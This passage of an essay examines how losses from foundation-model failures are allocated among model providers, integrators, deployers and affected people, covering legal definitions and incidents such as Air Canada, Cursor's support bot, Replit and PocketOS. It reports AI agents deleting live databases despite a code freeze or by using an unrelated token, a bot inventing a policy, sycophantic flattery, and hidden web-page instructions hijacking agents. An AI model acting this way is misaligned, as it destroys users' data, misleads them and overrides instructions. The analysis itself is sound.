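# Where harms from misbehaving foundation models land along the AI value chain

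## The firms and people along the AI value chain

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and used as the base for many different products. OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are foundation models. Training one takes so much money and computing power that few companies do it. Far more companies build products on top of these models, such as a program that sorts job applications or a chat window on a shop's website. Other organisations buy those products and use them on their customers or staff, and the output reaches people who may never have heard of the company that trained the model. Lawyers and regulators call this sequence the AI value chain, or supply chain. "Upstream" means nearer to the training of the model, and "downstream" means nearer to the people it affects.

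When a model gives a false answer, the person harmed often has no contract with the company that trained the model and may not know which company that was, so it is not obvious who ultimately bears the loss.

An invented example helps distinguish the parties. A travel agency with five employees pays a software firm $100 a month for the chatbot on its website. The software firm sells the same chatbot to many small travel businesses. It has never trained a model and pays a large AI company for access to one. A traveller with a $2,000 package holiday asks the chatbot about cancelling, and it wrongly answers that cancellation is free until 48 hours before departure. The real terms, which the agency had correctly loaded into the chatbot, refund only 20% for cancellations in the last two weeks. The traveller, who would otherwise have gone, cancels ten days before departure and gets $400 back.

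Nobody tampered with the chatbot or entered the wrong terms. This is a model-originated failure, which is a harmful output or action that arises from how the model behaves in ordinary use rather than from deliberate misuse or a mistake in the surrounding product.

### What each party does, knows and earns

The large AI company is the model provider, which trains a foundation model and supplies it to others. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) lists the model's architecture, training data and built-in safety mechanisms among the things the provider controls. But the provider may not know what customers will do with the model. Developers of older, single-task AI systems knew the task because they trained the system for it, and they usually had to start again for a new one. A foundation model gets its abilities from a much less specific exercise, such as filling in missing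 words across a huge body of text, and other firms can then adapt it to write children's stories or draft legal documents. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that a firm can adapt a model without knowing how it was built, and the original builder need not know how or why the firm is adapting it.

Model providers mostly charge by use. Anthropic's largest source of revenue is its API, which lets other firms' software send requests to the model, according to *Meet the father of Claude*, a profile of the company by one of its investors, InterCapital. API customers pay per token (a fragment of text) with no minimum commitment. Enterprise contracts and consumer subscriptions bring in the rest. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million, according to the securities filing cited in Rijo (2026),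 *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The company still made an operating loss that quarter, mainly because of expensive short-term computing capacity and a non-cash charge for a donation programme. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 had each brought in more than $10 million. A small software firm like the one in the travel case might not spend even $100,000 a year, and the traveller's question would earn the model provider perhaps a cent.

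That software firm is the integrator, the company that builds a product on someone else's foundation model and sells or offers it. It picks the model, connects it to the agency's booking terms, writes the standing instructions sent with every customer's question, and decides what the product is for. Teichmann's examples include a medical device company that puts a diagnostic model into software for clinicians. Some integrators also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data. An integrator keeps what remains of its customers' fees after paying for the model and its other costs. It knows its own product well but depends heavily on the model provider's documentation to understand the model's inner workings.

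The agency is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI product in its own work or with its customers. It supplies the customers and the setting. In Teichmann's account, the deployer controls who uses the system, for what tasks, and whether a human checks the results. Here, that check would mean one of five busy people reading chat logs. The agency earns nothing directly from the chatbot, but hopes to save staff time and perhaps take a booking at midnight.

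The last role is the affected person, who is anyone harmed by the system's output or action, whether or not they used it. The traveller is both the user and an affected person. A companion on the same booking who lost a seat because of the same answer would be an affected person but not a user.

No one in the AI value chain sees the whole chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that the company that trains a model knows its limitations and failure modes but not how people will use it, while the business at the other end knows how it uses the AI but may not know about failures that someone upstream has already identified. They give three reasons why a risk can stay hidden from that business. Firms upstream may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial reasons. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may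 come from the way several firms' technologies interact, and so appear only once the finished product is in use. This argument is based on firms' positions in the chain, not on a survey of what they know, but it fits the travel case closely. The agency knows its cancellation terms but not how often this particular model misstates them, and the model provider has never seen the terms.

A company that knows about a problem may still be unable to fix it. Brown (2023) warned in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that some companies that serve customers directly, perhaps including small businesses, will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. The agency can complain to the software firm or switch the chatbot off, but it cannot retrain the model.

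### Shorter and longer chains

Brown distinguished three basic arrangements: a company builds its AI system in-house, builds it on another company's API, or builds it for a particular customer. In the first, one company holds several positions in the chain. OpenAI, for example, trains the GPT models and also runs ChatGPT, the chatbot built on them. Microsoft's Copilot, however, is built on another company's model. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) uses these two products to show that when separate companies provide the model and the product, the product company may not have direct or full access to information about the model. If the traveller had asked ChatGPT about the cancellation terms, OpenAI would have been both model provider and integrator, and the agency would have had no part in the conversation.

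Teichmann notes that a large technology company can hold all three business positions at once if it also uses its product on its own customers or staff.

Some chains are longer. Many firms reach a model through a cloud computing company that hosts models from several suppliers. Schnurr observes that such a firm has a contract with the cloud company but may have none with the model provider. There can also be several integrators, working one after another or side by side. The software firm in the travel case, for example, might have bought a ready-made customer-service engine from another firm and added only the travel features. The agency would notice no difference, but a complaint about the false answer would have to pass through one more company.

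AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and can act through other software, make the value chain harder to map. Schnurr describes a financial adviser assembled from separate agents for data analysis, trading analysis, carrying out trades and evaluating risk. Each agent in such a system can run on its own model. Agents also call on outside web services while they work. The company behind such a service may not know that it has become part of an AI product, because the connection is made only when the software runs.

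### What the law calls them

Statutes cut up the same chain in different ways, and two of the commonest words, "provider" and "deployer", change meaning from text to text.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is roughly the product around the model. Its term for something very close to a foundation model is "general-purpose AI model". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a person or body that develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and brings it to market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. In the travel case, the large AI company is therefore the provider of a model, and the software firm is the provider of a system. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, gives almost the same example, in which a company puts someone else's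 model into a customer-facing chatbot and offers it under its own brand. The software firm is also a "downstream provider" because its system includes a model.

Article 3 also defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. This definition covers the agency but not the traveller. The article uses the phrase "affected persons" in its definition of AI literacy but does not define the phrase itself.

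The words "under its own name" can change the agency's legal role. If the agency had commissioned the chatbot and launched it as its own assistant, the wording of Article 3 would make it a provider, even though it would still have five employees and no more insight into the model.

Article 25 of the Act deals with suppliers of components for high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many tools for screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or other component for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A chatbot that answers questions about bookings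 is not high-risk, so the Act does not require such an agreement in the travel case. But if the agency began to rank job applicants with a general-purpose chatbot, it could become the provider of a high-risk system, because a deployer who changes a system's purpose in that way takes over the provider's role.

American AI laws usually use the terms "developer" and "deployer". The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It defines a developer as someone who develops an AI system that is sold or otherwise provided in the state, and a deployer as someone who deploys one for use there. On a plain reading, the software firm is a developer, and the model provider probably is too.

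Colorado's definitions are narrower. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. A component's maker counts as a developer if it designed or marketed the component for such a tool, but not if someone else built the component in without the maker's actual knowledge. That exception could matter a great deal to a company that sells one model for every purpose. Chatbots that only give information mostly fall outside the law if nobody markets or intends them for these decisions and a use policy forbids that use. The rules take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court challenge by the AI company xAI delays them, according to the law firm DWT's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

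In the academic literature, Reed and colleagues use "deployer" in another sense, to mean the firm that adapts a model for a more specific use. Under this definition, the software firm is the deployer and the agency is a "user". They find the Act's terms unhelpful because the firms in the middle need their own name.

| In the travel case | Plain term | EU AI Act | Texas law | Reed and colleagues |
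|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI company | Model provider | Provider (of a model) | Developer, probably | Developer |
| Software firm | Integrator | Provider (of a system) | Developer | Deployer |
| Travel agency | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Professional user |
| Traveller | Affected person and user | No defined role | Consumer | Non-professional user |

### First loss and final loss

The traveller paid $2,000, got $400 back and stayed at home. The remaining $1,600 is the first loss, the harm at the moment the failure happens, and it falls on the traveller. The final loss is what each party has lost after accounting for refunds, contracts, insurance and lawsuits.

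If the agency refuses to pay and the traveller decides that $1,600 is not worth a lawsuit, the traveller bears both the first loss and the final loss. If the agency refunds the money, the final loss moves to the agency. If the agency then claims against the software firm, and their contract limits claims to three months' fees, or $300, the agency loses $1,300, the software firm loses $300, and the model provider loses nothing. An insurer might cover part of the agency's share. These payments only redistribute the original $1,600 loss, while lawyers' fees and staff time add to the total. When the first loss is an injury or a ruined reputation, compensation can be passed along in the same way, but the person harmed still has the injury or the ruined reputation.

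A few legal terms describe these movements. A contract claim is a demand that the other party to an agreement make good on a promise it broke. The traveller has a contract with the agency, the agency with the software firm, and the software firm with the model provider, so a contract claim ordinarily reaches only the next company along. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm to someone who was owed that care. It does not depend on a contract, so the traveller may be able to bring a negligence claim against the companies behind the agency, though this is by no means certain. Strict liability is responsibility for harm without proof that the defendant was careless.

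The other terms describe arrangements between the businesses. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims of a stated kind. The software firm might indemnify the agency against copyright claims but not against wrong answers. A liability cap limits how much one party to a contract can recover from the other, like the three months' fees above. Recourse is the right of a party that has paid for a harm to recover some or all of the money from another party that shares responsibility for it. The agency used its recourse when it collected the $300. The software firm could now try the same with the model provider, under a different contract with its own cap.

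## When a failure comes from the model, and how it reaches the products built on it

If the software firm in the travel case wants the model provider to pay part of the $1,600, it will probably have to show that the false answer came from the model. This is hard to show because the same wrong sentence about cancellation can have several causes.

The failure in the travel case is model-originated because neither an integration error nor misuse caused it. An integration error is a mistake in the product around the model. The software firm would have made one if it had loaded last year's terms, or if its program had cut off the document before the paragraph on late cancellations. It would have been misuse if a traveller had spent an hour coaxing the chatbot into promising free cancellation in order to claim a refund. "Model-originated" describes only where the failure began, and the software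 firm might still have caught it by checking each answer against the terms before showing it.

### Finding where a failure began

A practical way to find the source of a failure is to change one part of the system at a time and see whether the failure goes away.

A product swap puts the same model into another product. If the model also misstates cancellation terms in a hotel's chatbot that a different firm built, the model is the likely source. A model swap puts other models into the same product. If they state the agency's terms correctly, that again points to the original model, but if they all fail, the fault is more likely in the product. A settings swap changes only the instructions or permissions, for example by adding a line that tells the chatbot to quote the terms word for word. If that line fixes the problem, the integrator at least had an easy fix available.

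Testing each swap once proves very little, since a model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, therefore asked each model every question 50 times. They cite earlier work on small open models in which asking only once missed 42% of the questions where performance had really changed.

A model's behavior can also depend on which company hosts it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compared nine model providers and seven companies that host models. It notes that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on the two services. If someone tries a model in another product on another host, any difference in behavior could come from either the product or the host.

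We can try the swaps on a real case, Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code. In spring 2026 its users complained for six weeks about worse results. Anthropic traced part of the trouble to a line it had added to the standing instructions on 16 April to make answers shorter. Together with other changes to the instructions, the line hurt coding quality, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the API and the models themselves were unaffected, so the same models presumably worked as before in other companies' products. The line also hurt quality with three different models, though all three were Anthropic's. This evidence points to an integration error by a company that was also the model provider. Even with full access to both the model and the product, Anthropic could not at first reproduce the reported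 problems in its own tests.

A fault can also occur between the trained model and the product. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes how bugs in the infrastructure that runs Claude degraded its answers in August and early September 2025. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) notes that routing errors alone affected up to 16% of requests. A product swap would have correctly pointed to the provider, but retraining the model would not have fixed the problem.

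### Hard cases

Suppose the agency never loaded any refund terms, and the chatbot tells a customer that refunds are available for 30 days. The same model might do this in other products, another model might reply that it has no information, and an instruction to refer such questions to staff might prevent the answer. All three could be true at once. The failure is still best read as model-originated, because asking a travel agency about refunds is ordinary use, and a model should never invent a rule when a document is missing. But the missing document made the failure more likely, and the software firm could have checked that the terms were loaded.

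Suppose the agency asks an agent to remove duplicate bookings, and the agent, which has permission to delete data, deletes the whole booking table. Similar deletions have happened to live databases at real businesses. Whoever granted the permission did not necessarily cause the loss, even though the same command would have produced only an error message without it. The agent needed the permission to do the job properly, and the permission did not select the wrong rows. Trying other models with the same instructions is more informative than considering what would have happened without the permission. If the other models delete only the duplicates, the first model made the error. If several of them also wipe the table, the instruction was probably unclear.

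An agent may also follow instructions hidden in a web page. Suppose the agency's agent visits a hotel's site to compare prices, and the page contains invisible text telling any AI reader to forward the customer's booking details to a stranger. Somebody planted that text on purpose, so on a strict definition this is misuse, even though neither the agency nor its customer misused anything. The attack works only because the model treats text it reads as instructions to follow, and a product swap would probably reveal the same weakness in every product that lets this model browse. If the page instead innocently advises human readers to cancel their old booking before making a new one, and the agent cancels the customer's booking, the failure is model-originated because there is no attacker.

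These cases are awkward because each swap tests for a factor that was necessary for the failure, and most failures have several. The booking table was lost because of a wrong command, a permission and the lack of a confirmation step. Changing any one of these would have saved the data, so the swaps cannot determine each factor's percentage of the blame. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that responsibility is harder to attribute when a value chain is spread over many firms.

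Few of the parties can run all the swaps. The agency cannot change the model or read the software firm's standing instructions, and the model provider has no copy of the finished product. Contracts may also restrict this testing. Six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined either restrict benchmarking outright or restrict competing uses in terms that might be broad enough to cover benchmarking.

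### Behaviour that every product inherits

An integrator that builds on a model gets the model's weaknesses along with its abilities. The integrator's instructions steer the model but don't change its parameters, the numbers set during training. This suggests that a model that misreads cancellation terms in one product will misread them in others, though the experimental evidence is mixed.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether systems with shared parts tend to fail the same people. Its measure divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For two systems that each fail 10% of people, the expected share is 1%, so if both fail the same 3%, the score is 3. Systems trained on the same data generally scored higher than systems trained on separate data from the same source.

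Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects on how much systems' failures overlapped. On photographs of faces, failures overlapped more among systems trained from scratch than among systems built on CLIP, a shared image model, which was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. On text, where they could compare only groups, not individuals, the overlap was greatest when they left the shared model untouched and trained just a small classifier on top of it. An integrator that only writes instructions also leaves the model untouched, so the text result may be more relevant to it. But both shared models are small and old by today's standards, and the tasks were simple, such as classifying film reviews.

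### Updates the integrator did not make

Behaviour inherited from a model is harder to manage because it can change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that was rolled out on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it could also validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

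The update combined several changes that had each looked good alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. Before launch, the update did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

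The Sunday patch removed much of the harm by changing the instructions, even though the cause lay in training. The model may therefore still be at fault when a settings swap succeeds.

OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, to add sycophancy tests, and to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT. Disclosure was still patchy across the industry in August 2026. OpenAI scored highest on Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard, with 23 of 37 points, but none of the seven providers with a comparable chatbot disclosed which dated model version the chatbot was running.

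ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product, so no outside integrator stood between the model and its users. When an outside firm builds on a model, its exposure to model changes depends largely on the name its software uses to request the model. A dated name should always refer to one version, while a general name points to whatever version is current. DeepSeek, a Chinese model provider, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so a firm that used that name throughout received new models without changing its own code. All nine providers offer dated or versioned names. These help, but filters and routing can still change behind a fixed name. No provider gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model being served was the one in its safety report.

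As evidence of how much updates can break, Chishti and colleagues repeat a well-known finding from 2023 that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% between March and June. In their own trial, a database function written by one Claude model passed every check one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced change to the model, but they ran each of their 25 prompts only three to five times, so the difference could easily be chance.

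Xu and Wu's evidence is much stronger. They put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the model's name in the request. They counted a model as reliably worse on a question if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. When they shuffled the results between models 1,000 times, almost no shuffle produced even one such drop. GPT-5.5 had a higher average score than GPT-5.4 on all three benchmarks, but it did reliably worse on 5% to 8.3% of the questions in each.

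The next move, to Sol, cut the instruction-following score by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points under marking that allowed small formatting slips. A human reader would hardly notice the difference, but software that needs an answer in an exact format might stop working. Xu and Wu picked benchmarks on which the models sometimes fail, so the percentages would probably be lower on easy questions. These were also openly named versions, which a firm could test before switching. However, a firm can't delay switching forever, because providers retire old models.

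A change can cause problems without a visible breakdown. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing companies' AI systems, describes a hypothetical travel assistant with instructions to list non-stop flights first. After a quiet update, it occasionally fails to follow them. Customer satisfaction slips, but no error message appears, and nobody spots the pattern for weeks.

### One fault at many companies

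If a hundred travel agencies use chatbots built on the same model, a bad update can reach all of them on the same day. Companies that use different models can also fail together.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies.

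Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are tempting, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) goes further, arguing that whether models agree "too much" depends on what one would expect of independent models, and on which models and questions one picks. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) adjusted for how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. They also measured how similar two models' writing was with a file-compression program, which can shrink two texts further together if they share patterns. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, models still agreed on wrong answers more than the adjusted baseline predicted. On a scale where 1 is the maximum possible excess, the excess averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for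 the least similar. So a carefully chosen second model can reduce shared failures, but buying from a second provider does not guarantee it. Shared failures also make the model swap a weaker test, because if the replacement has the same flaw, the failure will persist and the product will wrongly appear to be the cause.

An affected person needs at least one company's product to work. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial speech, image and text systems from 2020 to 2022. On one set of 2,000 spoken commands, three companies' systems had error rates of about 22%, 26% and 47%. All three failed on 12.9% of the commands, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors had been independent. Improvements to one system seldom fixed the inputs that both of the others also got wrong. Such inputs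 made up 27% of the errors the system could have corrected, but on average only 10% of those it did correct.

Kim and colleagues found something similar when they used language models to rank real CVs for simulated employers, each of which interviewed its top quarter. Even with 20 employers using a varied set of models, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen independently at random, about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants may have been poor fits, however. In a second simulation, where each employer could hire only one person, the applicants who found jobs did better on average when every employer used the same model, because the favoured applicants could choose among several offers.

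Results like this are one reason not to treat shared models as simply bad. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that many decision-makers who adopt the same algorithm can make worse decisions overall, even if it is the most accurate one for each alone. But Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that the usual objections to such sharing fail and that the remaining ones are not decisive. Even if they are right about whether sharing is bad on the whole, companies that share a weakness can still suffer from it at the same time.

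There is a simple formula for why adding more companies does not average the problem away. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and isolated the part of each trade that the gap between an asset's price and its true value did not explain. For a group of N traders, the variance (a measure of spread) of the average of that part is:

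(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance for a single trader and ρ is the average correlation between traders. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not change. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the fixed term at 0.010. Ten independent traders would reduce the variance to 0.0021, while ten traders as correlated as these would reduce it only to about 0.011.

Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models were more correlated. Sharing a provider made no significant difference in their study, whereas Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by roughly 2 to 7 percentage points on their two sets of exam questions. Ross and colleagues had only 21 pairs of models, so they could easily have missed an effect of that size.

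### When an error becomes an action

A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it. With an agent, software passes the model's output to another program as a command, which can run without anyone reading it first, using whatever permissions the account has.

Longer tasks also create more chances for error. If each step had a 1% chance of a harmful mistake, and the steps were independent, a 50-step task would include at least one about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Real steps are not independent, since an agent can notice a mistake and fix it, or build on it and make it worse.

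A second experiment by Ross and colleagues turned model outputs into orders in a simulated market. When the traders read neutral commentary, every order moved the price towards the asset's true value. The researchers then gave all the traders comments claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling them to trade on a lower figure. With only AI traders in the market, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline, and only 42% of the orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the price towards the true value. Giving every trader false commentary in every round is an extreme condition, and the team ran each set-up only three times. But the mechanism is the same as in the web-page case, where bad text turns into bad actions by every agent that reads it.

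### Changes made by fine-tuning

An integrator can also introduce a fault by training the model further. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) warns that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety features, sometimes unintentionally. For example, a provider might train a model to refuse to help users acquire chemical weapons, and the integrator's fine-tuning could override that training.

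A less dramatic version could happen in the travel business. Suppose the software firm fine-tunes its model on thousands of chats in which staff gave quick, confident answers. The model may get better at sounding like a travel agent but worse at flagging uncertainty about cancellation terms. Fine-tuning adjusts parameters that also shape the model's other behaviour, and nothing in the travel chats would preserve its caution.

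Williams and colleagues cite several experiments on this, including a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues whose title says that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". The experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so they do not show how easily fine-tuning compromises safety in current models.

The software firm can check whether the extra training changed the model's behaviour by putting the original model back into its product. If the original responds "I don't know" and the fine-tuned version outputs a made-up rule, the training caused the change. This test doesn't settle who is responsible for the change. EU law may in some cases treat the firm that modified a model as the provider of a new one.

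## Incidents in which businesses using a model bore the loss

Air Canada is a real counterpart to the travel agency that refunds its customer, having lost a small-claims case in 2024 over a chatbot's answer. Letters, company statements and court orders also show, at least partly, where the money went in several other cases.

### Air Canada's chatbot

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact the airline did not accept claims after travel, as stated on a page linked in the chatbot's answer. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights there and back and applied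 for the discount within a week, but Air Canada refused it.

Air Canada was the deployer, but the other parties in the chain can't be identified because the airline gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The chatbot may not have used a foundation model. Moffatt's conversation took place nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the facts fit a scripted answer that an employee entered wrongly as well as they fit one that a model made up. The case is still good evidence about who pays when a chatbot is wrong, even though it reveals little about how models fail.

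Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The famous claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity is a paraphrase by Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the tribunal and wrote that the airline was suggesting this "in effect". Rivers called it a remarkable submission and held that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had therefore committed negligent misrepresentation (carelessly making a false statement that someone reasonably relies on to their loss).

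The airline also cited its contract terms but never submitted them, so Rivers rejected that defence for lack of proof. A company that submitted its terms might succeed with the same defence, and other courts need not follow a small-claims decision.

Moffatt initially lost C$650.88, the difference between the price paid and the discounted fares. Air Canada offered a C$200 coupon. Fifteen months after the flights, Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, which covered the loss, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The decision mentions no supplier, so if the airline recovered money from one, it did not do so publicly.

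### Cursor's support bot

Anysphere makes Cursor, an assistant for programmers. It is mainly an integrator, but in April 2025 it also deployed an AI bot that answered its support emails under the name Sam. Cursor had begun logging users out when they switched devices, and Sam told those who asked why that this was expected behaviour under a new policy. According to eWeek, one email called the limit of one device per subscription "a core security feature". Cursor had no such policy, as co-founder Michael Truell soon wrote on Reddit.

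The users suffered first, because they were given false information about a product they were paying for. Fortune and the AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* both note that some users reportedly cancelled, but neither gives a figure for the lost revenue. Anysphere announced refunds for affected users, fixed the logouts and began labelling AI-written replies, according to Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations*.

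The first fault was an ordinary software bug that logged out users on slow connections, which would have annoyed them even if a human had answered their emails. The second was the bot's answer, which made a temporary bug look like a permanent restriction and so gave customers a much stronger reason to cancel. That answer resembles the hard case of the chatbot with no refund terms loaded, where the model invents a rule because it has no document to draw on. Anysphere chose to send such answers without a human check and under a human name.

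Neither which model was behind Sam nor any payment or change by its provider seems to be public. Anysphere would in any case have had trouble calculating its loss, since a company can't easily tell which customers left because of an email. Moffatt could calculate his by subtracting one fare from another.

### Replit and the code freeze

Replit, the integrator, offered to compensate a customer for his loss. Its platform lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software community SaaStr, had been working with the agent for nine days on an app that held a database of business contacts. Lemkin was the deployer, on a very small scale. The AI Incident Database lists Replit as both developer and deployer, so the listing doesn't show whose model the agent ran on.

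Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing in the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

The model failed in ordinary use when it ran a deletion command during a freeze, but the product made the failure possible. The agent could reach live data during development work, and evidently no technical lock enforced the freeze. Both were Replit's design choices, and a customer who used the platform to avoid dealing with databases could hardly have been expected to notice them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted as much when he wrote that the deletion should "never be possible".

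The loss was smaller than Lemkin first feared because Replit recovered the data, according to a Fast Company interview with Masad quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish university's blog post. Lemkin still lost working time and, for a while, had good reason to think the database was gone. NDTV reported that on 20 July, two days after Lemkin posted about the deletion, Masad promised to "refund him for the trouble" and investigate what had happened. The amount is not public. Such refunds usually cover the customer's fees, which may be far less than the lost time was worth.

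Replit also began separating development databases from live ones automatically, according to Tom's Hardware, and worked on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code. These were all changes to Replit's product. Nobody announced any payment or change by the model's provider. Lemkin was a well-connected customer who complained in public, and a less visible customer might not have heard from the chief executive over a weekend.

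### PocketOS and its car-rental customers

Nine months later, on Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the data of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Unusually, every company in the chain is known. Anthropic was the model provider (Claude Opus 4.6), Anysphere was the integrator (the agent ran in Cursor), PocketOS was the deployer, and a fourth company, Railway, hosted PocketOS's data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave a detailed account the day after the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

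The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when its login details failed to match. It searched for another way in and found a token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for everything in the company's Railway account. The agent used it to send Railway one command, which took nine seconds to delete a storage volume holding the live data.

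On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage, but about 30 hours after the deletion, Crane said the firms were working again with large gaps in their data.

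Railway later recovered everything. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and that the old command the agent used had made the backups look unavailable. Railway's dashboard already let users undo a deletion within 48 hours, but the command took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour undo window to the command.

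Several causes had to combine. Nobody asked the agent to delete anything, and its standing instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them, so this was a model-originated failure. But the agent's permissions mattered more here than in the earlier booking table example, where the agent needed the power to delete to do its job. This agent was fixing a login in a test environment and did not need a token that could erase live data. PocketOS left that token in a file, though Crane says the company would never have stored it had it known what the token could do. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. A narrower token or an undo period would have saved the data whatever the model did.

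Crane's post became famous for the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. The confession is much weaker evidence than the record of the command and the token's permissions, because a model's explanation of its earlier actions is just more output from the same model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* observes that Crane focused more on the surrounding systems than on the model. He left the question of the model's responsibility for later.

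PocketOS and the rental firms bore the losses from the disrupted weekend and had to reconcile their accounts. Railway covered the staff time for the recovery. Crane had contacted lawyers and mentioned no payment from Anysphere or Anthropic, though a settlement could have come after the post. Crane also reported no changes to Claude or Cursor.

PocketOS got its data back, but in another 2026 case an agent with access to a television production's server reportedly wiped the finished season, and the show could not air (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

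### Deloitte Australia's report

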